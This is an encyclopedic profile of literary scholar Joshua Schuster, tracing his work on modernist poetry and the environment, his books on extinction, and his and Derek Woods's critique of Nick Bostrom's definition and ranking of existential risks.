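# Joshua Schuster, literary scholar and critic of existential risk

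## Who is Joshua Schuster, and what did he study first?

Joshua Schuster is a professor of English at Western University in London, Ontario, who writes about American poetry, animal extinction and existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), about the dangers of machines that greatly outperform people in nearly every field. Schuster and Derek Woods both work in the environmental humanities, which study environmental questions through literature, history, philosophy and the arts. Schuster comes up in debates about AI risk because he and Woods wrote *Calamity Theory* (2021), a short critique of Bostrom's approach.

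By then Schuster was well into his career and had devoted much of it to poetry. In his early work, he examined why American poets and musicians in the first half of the twentieth century closely observed smoke, traffic, floods and animals, but hardly any of them argued for protecting anything.

### Training and posts

Schuster spent his early years in Toronto and then grew up in Walnut Creek, near Berkeley, California. He told Western News, his university's newspaper, that he was surrounded there by "intellectuals and activists". In 1997, while still an undergraduate, he published an essay on death in the thought of Heidegger, Foucault and Derrida. He received a BA in English from the University of Pennsylvania in 1998, then worked as a reporter for a Jewish newspaper in the San Francisco Bay Area. In 1999 he moved to Paris, where he completed a maîtrise (a French degree close to a master's)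 in philosophy at Nanterre in 2001.

In Paris he sat in on classes taught by Jacques Derrida, the philosopher behind deconstruction, a way of reading that looks for places where a text's own distinctions break down. Schuster remembered being a nervous student. More than any doctrine, he admired the way Derrida would take something from the news and work it into philosophy on the spot, and he told Western News that he wanted to do the same.

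He went back to Pennsylvania for a doctorate in English, which he finished in 2007 under Jean-Michel Rabaté, a scholar of literary theory and modernism, the experimental literature and art of roughly 1900 to 1950. His dissertation was titled "Modernist Biotopias: Vitalism and Organicism in Early Twentieth Century American Poetry". Vitalism and organicism both come from old arguments about what makes living things alive. Vitalists held that life depends on some force or principle that physics and chemistry leave out. Organicists held that the parts of a living thing make sense only through the whole, and many of them applied this idea to societies and works of art, comparing the growth of a good poem to that of a plant.

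Schuster was suspicious of organicism. When he arrived at Western, he was planning a book, "Organic Radicals", that would offer alternatives to it. He told Western News that "because the organic world view is failing", the early twentieth century got psychoanalysis, sociology, experimental form and the first ideas of ecology, which is a lot to attribute to the failure of one idea. Plenty of environmental writing relies on ideas of harmony and wholeness, but Schuster came to the environment through writers who had given up on both.

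In the same years, Schuster worked on a smaller project about Arakawa and Madeline Gins, an artist and a poet who designed buildings meant to help the people inside them avoid dying. He gave a talk on them in Paris in 2005 and published a chapter on them in 2010. He had therefore studied people who treated death as a design problem years before he wrote about transhumanists, who think people should use technology to exceed present human limits, including ageing and death.

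From 1996 to 2007, Schuster sat on the planning committee of the Kelly Writers House, a literary centre at the University of Pennsylvania, where he organised more than twenty readings, panels and symposia. He writes poems as well as criticism of poetry, and says that writing poems helps him think.

Western hired him as an assistant professor in 2008, after a year's fellowship at Pennsylvania, and promoted him to associate professor in 2015 and full professor in 2023. Since 2010 he has also belonged to the university's Centre for the Study of Theory and Criticism, which awards master's degrees and doctorates in critical theory, the philosophical and cultural analysis of the social and political assumptions behind ideas. He has taught undergraduate courses such as "Green Literature" and "The Poetics of Barack Obama" and a graduate course on existential risk.

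Schuster became the centre's director in 2023 for a term ending in 2026. Western University (2025) advertised for a director to start on 1 July 2026, and its *Core Faculty* page lists Schuster as on sabbatical from that day until June 2027. Someone else has presumably taken over, though the university's pages name no successor and its *Administrative Faculty and Staff* page still lists him in the post. His curriculum vitae contradicts a Western University profile that describes him as an associate professor and dates the directorship to 2012.

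### *The Ecology of Modernism*

"Organic Radicals" never came out under that title. Schuster published his first book, *The Ecology of Modernism: American Environments and Avant-Garde Poetics*, in 2015. Poetics is the study of how poems and other literary works are made and how they produce meaning. The book's main aim is to look for the environment in how modernists built their works, as well as in what they wrote about.

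Schuster told Western News that he had wanted to know how American writers between 1900 and 1950 dealt with environmental issues, and that he found "only uneven or occasional engagement". He compared them with Henry David Thoreau, the nineteenth-century author of *Walden*, who thought about such issues constantly. Modernism falls in the middle of the gap of several decades between Thoreau's generation and the green movement of the 1960s.

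In *The Ecology of Modernism*, Schuster argues that American modernists had a keen environmental aesthetic but no environmental ethic. Someone with an environmental aesthetic treats their surroundings as artistic material, such as the colour of smoke, the noise of a street or the monotony of a plain. An environmental ethic is a view about what people owe to land and animals, and what they ought to stop doing.

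In *The Ecology of Modernism*, Schuster (2015) argues that the modernists' failure to develop an environmental ethic was a deliberate choice. He says they could see the damage and many of them liked how it looked. He rejects ignorance as an explanation, even though ecology was a young science and Rachel Carson did not publish *Silent Spring*, her book on pesticides, until 1962.

Schuster's first example, Walt Whitman's "Crossing Brooklyn Ferry", is older than modernism. Whitman watches the harbour from the boat and, near the end, tells the river, ships and factories to carry on: "Burn high your fires, foundry chimneys! cast black shadows at nightfall!" He wants more smoke because the fires mean that the city is alive, and because he finds the black shadows and furnace light beautiful at dusk. Schuster calls this theme "regeneration through pollution" and follows it through later works. (The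 phrase probably plays on *Regeneration through Violence*, Richard Slotkin's 1973 history of the American frontier myth, in which settlers renew themselves by fighting.) Industrial waste here stands for energy and a fresh start, and an artist who sees it that way has little reason to campaign against it.

The choice may not always have been deliberate. Some poets may have considered an environmental demand and turned it down, while others were busy with something else. Schuster's own remarks to Western News fit the busy poets better. He said modernists had other "massive issues" in front of them, among them technology, new sexual and racial relations, fascism and communism, while concern for farms and animals "was there all along" and had merely lost some of its activist intention. Because the explanation can differ from one person to another, the thesis has to be considered artist by artist,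 which is how he organised the book.

Marianne Moore is the hardest case for Schuster, since she wrote about animals all her life and cared how people treated them. He approaches her through the fable, which gives an animal a voice in order to teach people a lesson. The form is awkward for animal rights because a fox that talks about human vanity teaches readers nothing about foxes. Moore knew the form well and later translated La Fontaine's fables. Schuster's chapter concerns the morals of what he calls her "animal monologues". She was the modernist most likely to develop an ethic from close observation of animals, which makes her at best a partial exception to any claim that the modernists had no ethic at all.

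Schuster finds the environment in Gertrude Stein's style. He calls this "ambience", the surroundings one is in without looking straight at them. The example he gave Western News was a Stein poem about the American Midwest, written so flatly that reading it feels something like being there. The poem contains no description of the plains and no plea on their behalf. A reader looking for statements about nature in Stein will find few, and Schuster would reply that this reader is looking in the wrong place. That reply is good as far as it goes, but it also shows how far an environmental aesthetic can get from anything a conservationist could use.

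The chapter on the blues complicates the book's thesis most. It covers what floods, droughts and pestilence in the American South did to Black farmers and artists, and it also discusses Langston Hughes, who wrote poems in blues form. Songs of the period often describe these events. Charley Patton recorded blues about the Mississippi flood of 1927 and about the boll weevil, the beetle that ruined cotton crops. It doesn't make much sense to say that a singer whose county is under water has chosen not to develop an environmental ethic. A song about who got out of the flood and who had to stay is already a moral complaint, though it is aimed at people and not made on behalf of the river. "Regeneration through pollution" describes spectators like Whitman on his ferry, but it fits the people harmed much less well, since nobody in these songs enjoys the pollution. The book is stronger for including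 them, even though they somewhat weaken its thesis.

Schuster's chapter on noise as an "ecological aesthetic" discusses the composer John Cage, best known for *4′33″* (1952), in which the performer plays nothing and the audience hears whatever sounds come from the room and the street. Cage is useful to the argument because he continues the avant-garde's formal experiments while criticising its failure to engage with ecology. In later life he liked to say that he enjoyed listening to traffic because it was always different. Whitman also enjoyed the noise of the harbour, but Cage's listening is closer to an ethic because it involves giving up control over the sounds. In a 2011 talk, Schuster connected Cage's chance music to "ecological ethics" and to the idea of using things without owning them.

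The chapter that follows the one on Cage, "Contaminated Life", is about life after Rachel Carson and deals with biopolitics, Foucault's term for how governments manage the biological life of whole populations. Carson had described synthetic chemicals moving through soil, water, animals and people, and after her it was much harder to treat pollution as part of the background.

The Association for Literature, Environment, and Culture in Canada, where Schuster had been secretary from 2012 to 2014, gave the book its first Alanna Bondar Memorial Book Prize in 2016. Reviews followed in *American Literature*, *Twentieth Century Literature* and the *Journal of Modern Literature*. The last of these, *The Dirty Green* (2018), emphasises the more hopeful side of Schuster's claim, that industrial pollution marked many modernist works and that readers can find an initial environmental awareness in those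 marks. His publisher had instead advertised the book as being about poets who deliberately declined to be green, and Schuster himself has described it both ways.

He also told Western News that this was the first book to make a larger argument about modernism and the environment. That seems right for American poetry but too strong for modernism in general, since Jeffrey Mathes McCarthy's *Green Modernism*, on English fiction, came out the same year. A later review in EuropeNow names both books among the works that Andrew Kalaidjian builds on in *Exhausted Ecologies*. Kalaidjian, who writes mainly about British and other Anglophone authors, argues that modernist experiments in narrative helped change how the public understood nature, and so prepared the way for environmental activism. He and Schuster discuss mostly different writers, so both could be right, but anyone who accepts both arguments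 has to explain why the same kind of experiment encouraged activism in one place and hindered it in another.

### Oil, Will Alexander and messages to other planets

*The Ecology of Modernism* closes with an afterword on oil. Schuster had been giving a talk called "Where Is the Oil in Modernism?" since 2011, and it became a chapter in the collection *Petrocultures* in 2017. The cars, aeroplanes and fast cities that modernists celebrated increasingly ran on oil, yet far fewer poems are about the fuel than about the speed. The missing ethic therefore seems less like a choice than like a dependence too ordinary to notice. Schuster also wrote an essay for *Essential Elements* (2016), a book of photographs by Edward Burtynsky, who is famous for very large pictures of mines, refineries and other industrial landscapes.

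The poet Schuster has studied longest is Will Alexander, who was born in Los Angeles in 1948 and has written more than twenty books. *Will Alexander's Epics of the Surreal*, in The Nation, describes his method as a "homespun poetics of Afrocentric surrealism". His long poem "Asia" is spoken collectively by rebel Buddhist monks who hover invisibly over occupied Tibet and wage "astral warfare" on the invaders. Alexander takes his vocabulary from the sciences and many religions, and his poems can be very hard to read. The poet Charles Bernstein (2025), in *Will Alexander's Wild Syncretism*, compares reading him to looking up in a planetarium with no educational voice-over.

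Schuster was lecturing on the poet Will Alexander by 2007 and published an article on him ten years later. The main addition to his books since his 2023 curriculum vitae is *Will Alexander's Poetics*, which he edited and Palgrave Macmillan published in September 2025. It collects essays and responses by twenty other writers and scholars, an interview Schuster recorded with Alexander over two days in Los Angeles, and a long unpublished poem.

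In the introduction, Schuster openly advocates for Alexander, ranking his work "among the most exceptional writing on the planet today". He thinks some early readers were wrong to treat Alexander as a self-taught outsider, because Alexander openly names his influences, including Arthur Rimbaud, Octavio Paz and Aimé Césaire, and often supplies glossaries for his stranger words. Schuster also defends the mystical and heretical material as a store of imagination about "how to live together on Earth", which people lose if they keep only the knowledge that the authorities of the day approve. He doesn't claim that this material is as well supported as science. One would still have to show, case by case, whether a given piece of heretical wisdom contains such guidance.

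In the same introduction, Schuster writes that the book is for readers today, in ten years, in a hundred years and in 10,000 years. He had already imagined a reader that distant in 2016, when he reviewed *The Xenotext* as if he were reading it ten thousand years later. *The Xenotext* is Christian Bök's project to write a poem into the DNA of a bacterium tough enough to outlast civilisation. In 2017 Schuster gave a talk asking how long a lyric poem can last. People who work on existential risk also think about the very distant future, but they usually estimate how many people might live then and what their lives would be worth, while Schuster asks whether anyone then could read what we write.

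In 2023 Schuster described a further book he was planning, "Another Poetry Is Possible: On Love and Planets", as a project in "very early stages". It would join poetics to SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which astronomers scan the sky for signals from other civilisations. He wants SETI's theory and technology to help in reading the history of poetry, and poetics to contribute to SETI research. He had tried out the idea, under the name "exopoetics", at a 2017 academic conference on UFOs and aliens, and in 2022 he published an article with the Kantian title "Critique of Alien Reason" in the journal *SubStance*.

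The half about poetry is easy to see. One planned chapter is on the envoi, the short closing stanza in which a poet sends the poem off to find its reader. Poets writing an envoi don't know who will receive the poem, or when, or whether they will still be alive. Anyone who beams a message at another star is in the same position, and may also have no language, body or history in common with the receiver. Poetics might help astronomers compose messages, where questions of address and tone come up, but it is hard to see how it would help them pick a faint signal out of noise. The book was not among the titles in Schuster's 2025 author note.

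## How did he move from poetry to extinction and existential risk?

Schuster began giving talks on extinction in 2011, four years before *The Ecology of Modernism* came out. That April he gave his talk on John Cage in Toronto and another, "American Extinction", at a conference on Romanticism and evolution at Western. By September he had a talk called "What Is Extinction?", a title he reused for the book he published twelve years later.

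Zoo tigers made Schuster curious about extinction. In *How to Think About Extinction*, a profile for Western, Copuroglu reports that Schuster wondered how there could be about 3,000 tigers in the wild and more than 10,000 in captivity. Most of the captive tigers are inbred or crossbred, he said, and zoos can't release them, so a head count makes tigers look much safer than they are. Schuster concluded that understanding what extinction means for tigers requires understanding "what makes a tiger, tiger".

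Schuster examined what the word "extinction" covers, much as he would read a poem. He told Copuroglu that he was "close reading extinction" in biology, conservation science, philosophy and technology as well as in literature. He tried out much of the material in talks on photographs of last animals (2013), on the Holocaust and the return of the bison (2015), and on "Last Peoples and Lost Worlds" and "Last Fictions" (2016). About halfway through the project, he decided that he couldn't write about vanishing animals without also writing about the people involved, including their violence towards each other.

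### Last humans and last animals

Schuster (2015), in *The Future of the Extinction Plot*, separates "last man" stories from "last animal" stories. In a last man story, civilisation has collapsed and the future is hard to imagine because no people will live in it. In a last animal story, readers mourn a single creature while modern life carries on around it. Mary Shelley wrote both. In *The Last Man* a plague wipes out humanity and leaves the animals alone. Schuster reads *Frankenstein* as a last animal story, because the creature is the only one of its species and wants a mate. (The creature also reads Milton, so "animal" is a bit of a stretch.)

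His main example is Octavia Butler's *Xenogenesis* trilogy, finished in 1989, which combines the two plots. A nuclear war has killed most people and most land animals. Aliens called the Oankali have taken the survivors onto their ship and offer them a choice between interbreeding with the Oankali and living sterile on Earth. The Oankali also store genetic material from Earth's plants and animals. "We have prints of all of you," they tell the humans, and they see no contradiction in keeping the prints while life on Earth dies out.

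Schuster compares the Oankali's collection with real ones. The San Diego Zoological Society started its Frozen Zoo in 1975, and by the time he wrote, it held samples from more than 8,400 animals. Such places keep sperm, eggs and skin cells in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. He visited a much smaller collection at the Toronto Zoo, kept in tanks in a small room next to a lab. The tanks leak slowly, so staff refill them every week. Nobody there was trying to make animals from scratch. The practical benefits included being able to send chilled elephant sperm to another zoo instead of sending the elephant.

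Other environmental scholars had criticised frozen zoos for putting genes before bodies and species before individual animals. Schuster largely agrees, and adds that the procedures can be painful, often fail and tend to favour charismatic species. But he also thinks people should keep asking "whether invasiveness is preferable to extinction". His visit to Toronto helped him consider that question, because the work he saw there was "plodding science", not the rescue from the flood suggested by a name like "The Frozen Ark", which a facility in England uses.

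The article matters to Schuster's later work because existential risk, as Bostrom describes it, closely resembles a last man story. Schuster already had a name for that kind of story, and had objected to how it treats animals, three years before he gave his first talk on existential risk.

In 2017 he published two more articles, "Photographing the Last Animal" and "Life after Extinction", and a book chapter on the bison. He also received a $66,800 grant for 2017 to 2022 from Canada's federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. His CV doesn't name the project, but the dates suggest it was his work on extinction.

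### Finding Bostrom

In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of the feminist technology podcast The Good Robot, Schuster described how he came across Bostrom. He was trying to read everything he could on extinction and "stumbled on to" the field of existential risk, and Bostrom in particular. He was impressed that Bostrom had "a pretty remarkably developed understanding of extinction", reached from a direction Schuster had not considered. He also saw immediately how far Bostrom's thinking was from his own, and felt that "there was a conversation there to be had".

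Schuster gave no date for the move, but he had made it by June 2018, when he gave a talk called "Existential Risk and Environmental Thought" at the University of Victoria. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out four years earlier, so he joined the debate fairly late. He had already worked on animals for seven years, and discussion of them was what he found most lacking in the debate. He told The Good Robot that very few people in the field mention animal extinction, even though studying it is an obvious way to learn how extinctions happen and what follows when a form of life is gone. He was also "astonished" at how little they wrote about consent, consultation and participation.

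The complaint about animals is a fair criticism of Bostrom's definition, which mentions only intelligent life, but it is less fair to the field as a whole. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the annual chance that natural causes would drive humans extinct, and they checked their estimate against how long other mammal species and earlier human species had lasted. Still, that kind of work uses animals as a source of survival times. Schuster wanted researchers to look at particular cases, including who hunted the animals, who lived alongside them and what else disappeared with them, and an average survival time for mammal species doesn't include those details.

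Schuster first planned to cover existential risk in one chapter of *What Is Extinction?*. Copuroglu reports that Schuster found he had too much to say for one chapter and made it a separate book, *Calamity Theory*. It came out in 2021, two years before the larger study.

### Derek Woods and *Calamity Theory*

Derek Woods earned a first degree in English and forest science and a master's at the University of British Columbia, then a second master's and a doctorate at Rice University in Houston. According to his McMaster University faculty page, he still contributes to botanical research, and he has published in *Forest Ecology and Management* as well as in journals of literary theory. He was teaching English at British Columbia when *Calamity Theory* appeared, and in 2022 he moved to McMaster, in Hamilton, Ontario, to teach communication and media.

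Woods studies ecology partly as a history of ideas and machines. According to his UBC profile, he is writing a book, *What Is Ecotechnology?*, about how cybernetics (the theory of feedback and control) influenced ecology. The book also covers terrariums and terraforming, which is remaking another planet so that people could live on it. Both depend on the idea that people can build and run a small world. Woods is also working on a second book, about scales too large or too small for the senses. That interest is useful for reading authors who go from one person's death to the loss of everyone who might ever live.

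Woods's doctoral supervisor at Rice was Cary Wolfe, a theorist of posthumanism. Woods told The Good Robot that he had learned from Wolfe to distinguish posthumanism from transhumanism. Transhumanists, as Woods describes them, want to multiply a few human abilities, mainly reason. Posthumanists like Wolfe think it was always wrong to see the human as a mind separable from its body and from other species. Schuster also knew Wolfe's work, and in 2021 he reviewed Wolfe's book on the poet Wallace Stevens.

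Schuster and Woods began talking about existential risk, found that much of Woods's research was heading the same way, and decided to write the book together. Woods said on the podcast that Schuster "really is the first author on this project" and took the lead because of his research on extinction. Schuster's "How to Write the Disaster" and an essay by Woods on scale had appeared earlier in the same 2014 issue of the *minnesota review*.

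Woods was interested in existential risk for different reasons than Schuster. People in the environmental humanities often study fears and fantasies about the end of the world, and he saw existential risk as another version of these. He was also struck by how much money technology billionaires had put into the field, and thought that studying it could teach him something about "the ideology of Silicon Valley". Reading a philosophy as the ideology of its donors can help explain why it caught on, but it doesn't show that its arguments are wrong.

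The University of Minnesota Press published Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory* in Forerunners: Ideas First, a series of short works that present arguments still in development. Many of them grow out of talks, articles or blog posts. The series also includes Kathryn Yusoff's *A Billion Black Anthropocenes or None* (2018), which is widely read in the environmental humanities. *Calamity Theory* is 136 pages long, with an introduction, three chapters and a conclusion on Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", an essay in the form of a letter from a blissful future being. The press hosts the book free online under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and share it unchanged for non-commercial purposes.

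Woods told The Good Robot that the book concentrated on the early model of existential risk and its philosophical roots, and that many people now in the field do something closer to ordinary policy analysis of future threats. The book is therefore mainly about Bostrom and a few others, and its criticisms of them may not apply to everyone who now uses the term.

Schuster presented the argument at a conference on science and technology studies in Toronto in September 2021, at Heidelberg University's centre for apocalyptic studies in January 2022 and at a humanities centre in Cambridge that October. In December 2022 he gave a talk at the University of York called "De-extinction and Existential Risk", which combined the subjects of his two extinction books.

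### *What Is Extinction?*

Fordham University Press published the longer book, *What Is Extinction?*, in February 2023. Schuster (2023) argues that the meaning of extinction has changed over the past two centuries, along with the events through which people encountered it and the media they used to record it. He opens with what he calls "melancholic knowledge", the remaining populations of some famous mammals, including 20,000 lions and 7,000 cheetahs. He spends the rest of the book arguing that extinction is more than the countdown to zero that such numbers suggest.

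The first of the six chapters is about photographs of last animals. The subject suits his argument well, because nothing in such a picture shows that the animal is the last one. A photograph of a thylacine, the striped marsupial predator of Tasmania, would look the same if thousands more were alive. The caption and what the viewer already knows make it a picture of extinction.

The second chapter, on Indigenous peoples and anthropology, examines accounts of a man known as Ishi. His story shows both the strength and the danger of Schuster's claim. Settlers in northern California had killed almost all the Yahi people by the 1870s. In August 1911, a starving Yahi man came out of the hills near Oroville. Anthropologists from the University of California took him to live in their museum in San Francisco. He would not tell them his name, so they called him Ishi, which means "man" in his language.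 He made arrowheads for visitors, recorded songs and stories on wax cylinders, and died of tuberculosis in 1916.

Newspapers called Ishi the last wild Indian in North America and treated the end of his people as a curiosity. Anthropologists saw an emergency, because they had to record the language before its last speaker died. Theodora Kroeber's *Ishi in Two Worlds* (1961) told a wide public about the massacres, and many readers came to see the deaths as a crime. What readers thought had happened, and who they held responsible, depended a great deal on who told them about the deaths.

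Calling someone the "last" of a people is dangerous. Copuroglu reports that Schuster found people using the language of extinction to colonise Indigenous peoples. Describing a people as dying out like a species suggests that nobody in particular is killing them and that nobody needs to give the land back. The word was also partly wrong for Ishi. The Yahi were one branch of the Yana, and in 2000 the Smithsonian Institution returned his brain, which it had kept since 1917, to two tribes that include Yana descendants.

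The third chapter turns to fiction, with H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895) as its example. Wells's traveller finds that humanity has split into two species, then goes on millions of years to a beach with giant crabs and no people. Fiction about the last human always needs someone left to tell the story, and Wells solves this problem by having the traveller return to his own time.

Schuster's fourth chapter, on the Holocaust, examines how the Nazis sorted animals and landscapes, as well as people, into Germanic and foreign. During this period, the zoo directors Lutz and Heinz Heck bred cattle to look like the aurochs, the extinct wild ox of Europe. Hermann Göring, a member of the government that was murdering Europe's Jews, supported Lutz's efforts to return the animals to the forests. This is good evidence that ideas about which animals belong in a place can be connected to ideas about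 which people do. It doesn't show that conservationists who want to restore a species today share those ideas, and a book that discusses genocide and species loss together needs to make that clear throughout.

The fifth chapter, "Critical Theory for the Critically Endangered", takes its title from the conservation category for species at extremely high risk of dying out in the wild. The sixth is about de-extinction, the attempt to use biotechnology to recreate extinct species or close substitutes for them. De-extinction raises a harder version of Schuster's earlier question about tigers. In 2003 scientists in Spain cloned a bucardo, a wild goat that had died out three years earlier, and the kid lived for a few minutes. In 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf by making twenty edits to the grey wolf genome. Whether it had depends on what makes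 an animal a dire wolf, and most outside biologists thought that twenty edits to a grey wolf were not enough.

Schuster's main claim is convincing if he means that people understand the loss of a species differently, and that this affects what they try to save. A stronger version is less convincing, because extinction still has a plain biological sense, in which a species is extinct once its last member has died, and no photograph or novel changes that. Only de-extinction puts the biological sense itself in doubt.

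*Choice*, which advises libraries on what to buy, rated the book "Essential". The journal *ISLE* called it a "rich mosaic of historical, cultural, and theoretical contexts", and the H-Net reviewer praised it as a study of "finitude itself". These quotes come from the publisher's publicity, which leaves out any complaints. A study of finitude, however, will be less useful to readers who want to know which species to protect first than to those who want to know why that question is so hard to think about.

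The book also won the twenty-fifth Susanne M. Glasscock Humanities Book Prize in November 2024. Texas A&M University's *25th Susanne M. Glasscock Book Prize* describes the award as one for interdisciplinary work that appeals to academic and wider audiences. Soon afterwards, Western gave him a university-wide prize, citing all three of his books (Western University, *2025 Faculty Scholar and Research Award Winners*, 2025).

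By then he was also speaking to the public about climate change. He joined a panel on it at a literary festival in London, Ontario, in November 2022, and in December 2024 he and his colleague Kirsty Robertson talked to Western News about how art and literature can spur people to act. He told Copuroglu that reading a poem is "always renewable" and doesn't drain the planet's resources. That's true, but he has good reason to know that attention doesn't always lead to action, since his first book describes many artists who looked closely at smoke and floods and did nothing to stop them.

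## What does he object to in how existential risks are defined and ranked?

Most of Schuster's objections start from the wording of Bostrom's definition. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Schuster questions this wording in *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, an essay for CAPAS, Heidelberg's centre for apocalyptic studies, and he did much the same on The Good Robot. He asks why the definition says "intelligent life", what "intelligent" means, and what sort of potential people would be losing.

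### The wording of the definition

Schuster finds "Earth-originating intelligent life" a strange thing to value, because it is neither human life nor all life and might one day be a form of AI. He reads the phrase correctly. Bostrom presumably wanted to include descendants who are no longer biologically human, such as people who have copied their minds into computers. But Bostrom doesn't keep to his own wording, because his list of sudden extinctions includes a badly programmed superintelligence that wipes out humankind. That machine would be intelligent and come from Earth, so on a literal reading intelligent life would have survived.

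Bostrom's 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", mostly fixes this problem. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique from inside the field, quotes the newer definition, which refers to the destruction of life's potential for "desirable future development". Under that wording, a machine that killed everyone and then did nothing worthwhile would count as a catastrophe.

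Schuster's second complaint is that Bostrom has only a "very limited rationalistic" idea of intelligence and ignores its emotional, artistic and social kinds. The 2002 paper never defines the word. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, the third chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods add that Bostrom places some trust in IQ tests. The 2002 paper partly supports this, because Bostrom wonders in it whether advanced society depends on having enough "intellectually talented individuals", and whether such people have too few children, a worry with an ugly history in eugenics. He then sets the worry aside because IQ scores have been rising and human evolution is too slow to matter. In 1998 he had written that a superintelligence would surpass people in general wisdom and social skills as well as in science, so his idea of intelligence is broader than Schuster suggests.

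Schuster and Woods borrow a more serious objection from the theorist Claire Colebrook. She argues that Bostrom makes intelligence the thing to preserve, so that its loss would be extinction while the loss of a people is "merely" genocide. She thinks such a scale ends up ranking people. But Bostrom's definition uses intelligence as a threshold that every human society passes, and it doesn't value a clever person's life above anyone else's. Her objection is stronger against what Bostrom says about posthumans, because he expects their lives to be better than ours.

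Schuster objects most to the word "potential". He told The Good Robot that he found it "really astonishing" that never becoming transhuman could count as a disaster, and Bostrom's 2002 paper does count it as one. Bostrom sorts existential disasters into four kinds. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, people survive but never become posthuman. In a shriek, a posthuman world arrives but contains only a small part of the good it might have had. Whimpers are posthuman civilisations that gradually lose what we value. Schuster asked how useful these terms from T. S. Eliot are, though only "bang" and "whimper" come from the end of "The Hollow Men".

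One of Bostrom's crunches is "technological arrest", in which the posthuman world proves too hard to build. Another is a stable world government, perhaps run by a religious or ecological movement, that permanently stops technological progress. As Cremer and Kemp point out, this implies that if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress, their history would fall in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

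But two outcomes can share a category without being equally bad, and Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs. Schuster also goes too far when he writes that the definition covers any political tendency that would "forestall or prevent" the advance of intelligence. The loss has to be permanent and drastic, so a fifty-year pause in research wouldn't normally qualify. Bostrom does consider counting an eighty-year delay, because almost everyone now alive would die before it ended, but he leaves the question open. In 2013 he argued that even people who don't want to be posthuman have reason to fear permanent limits, because people are so unsure what is valuable that they should keep their options open. A society that chose a simple life would keep its potential if it could still change its mind.

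Later philosophers have made the definition more abstract. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves suggests, without claiming to prove it, that a definition based on lost potential is equivalent to one based on expected value, which is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability. Someone who thinks the best future has little technology and many animals could also use the expected-value definition. This answers much of Schuster's complaint about technology, but it leaves open who decides what is valuable, and he thinks the field has hardly consulted anyone about that.

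### Genocide and the arithmetic of extinction

Bostrom arranges risks in a grid according to how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Genocide is terminal but local, and Bostrom notes that it happened to "several Indian nations", so the destruction of the Yahi would belong in that category.

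Colonial famines, which a host of The Good Robot podcast raised, would mostly rank even lower. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed about three million people under British rule, but Bengalis survived as a people, so it would presumably count as local and endurable. Woods objected on the podcast that this way of thinking reduces such events to blips on the way to a greater intelligence. In his CAPAS essay, Schuster calls the field's treatment of genocide "unnecessarily callous".

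The passage that best supports them comes just after the grid, where Bostrom lists disasters including both world wars, smallpox and AIDS, and writes that from the perspective of humankind even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He says they have not significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness. This is hard to accept about the Second World War unless the total includes a very long future. Schuster's "unnecessarily" seems fair, since Bostrom's argument would work just as well without the sentence.

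The two sides would disagree about which of two policies is better. One would certainly prevent a genocide of a million people. The other would lower the chance of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million. The numbers come from Bostrom's 2013 paper, although he compares the second policy with saving a million lives and doesn't mention genocide. He supposes that Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. A hundred-millionth of 10¹⁶ is a hundred million, so in expectation the second policy saves a hundred times as many lives as the first.

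Schuster and Woods write that reducing existential risk makes sense only in "concrete situations of suffering", including colonialism and racism, so they wouldn't begin by adding up lives. On that view, genocide comes first. Others can stop its perpetrators, its victims can say what help they need, and if it succeeds, a people and its way of life are gone, whatever happens to everyone else.

Bostrom's arithmetic counts each victim of the genocide as one life, the same as anybody born a million years from now. But almost all of the hundred million people the other policy would save in expectation don't exist yet. About eight billion people are alive now, so lowering the chance of extinction by one hundred-millionth would save eighty of them in expectation, while preventing the genocide would save a million. If the policy instead lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point,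 it would save eight million living people in expectation, more than preventing the genocide would, even if future generations weren't counted. So the disagreement is partly about whether possible people count as much as actual ones, and partly about whether anyone can know that a policy lowers the chance of extinction by such a tiny amount.

A defender of Bostrom can also say that classifying risks by scope need not rank their moral importance. Bostrom himself says that calling a risk endurable doesn't make it "acceptable or not very serious". That is a good defence of the grid, but he goes on to rank moral aims. He ends the paper with a rule of thumb he calls Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. He grants that there are other moral aims, but he also contrasts serious work with "feel-good projects". Forethought's *Beyond Existential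 Risk* quotes a stronger statement from his "Astronomical Waste" (2003), that reducing existential risk is "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who want the largest total of well-being and are neutral about risk.

The ranking also affects what Bostrom would permit. In the 2002 paper he argues that a state or coalition might have to attack a country that refused to regulate a technology able to destroy the biosphere. He wants the attack to be no larger than necessary and suggests compensating the country's people. Even so, a very small group would decide for everyone that the danger was real.

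### Animals and the people who live with them

Schuster thinks the ranking also gives too little weight to animals. Bostrom classes threats to biodiversity as endurable, and he leaves biodiversity loss off his list of bangs because it seems too unlikely to wipe out humanity. Schuster responds with an argument from Winona LaDuke, an Anishinaabe writer and activist. He said on The Good Robot that every animal extinction also involves the oppression of people, particularly Indigenous communities.

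The American bison, which Schuster had written about, is an example of what she means, although the species survived. Hunters reduced tens of millions of bison to several hundred by the late 1880s. Some US Army officers welcomed the slaughter because the Plains peoples lived off the herds and couldn't hold out against the army without them.

This is false as a claim about every extinction, since most species died out before there were any people. Dutch sailors found no inhabitants to oppress when they landed on Mauritius in 1598, and the dodo was extinct within about a century. The claim works much better as a pattern in colonial history, where researchers who find that an animal population collapsed can check whether people were also being driven off the land.

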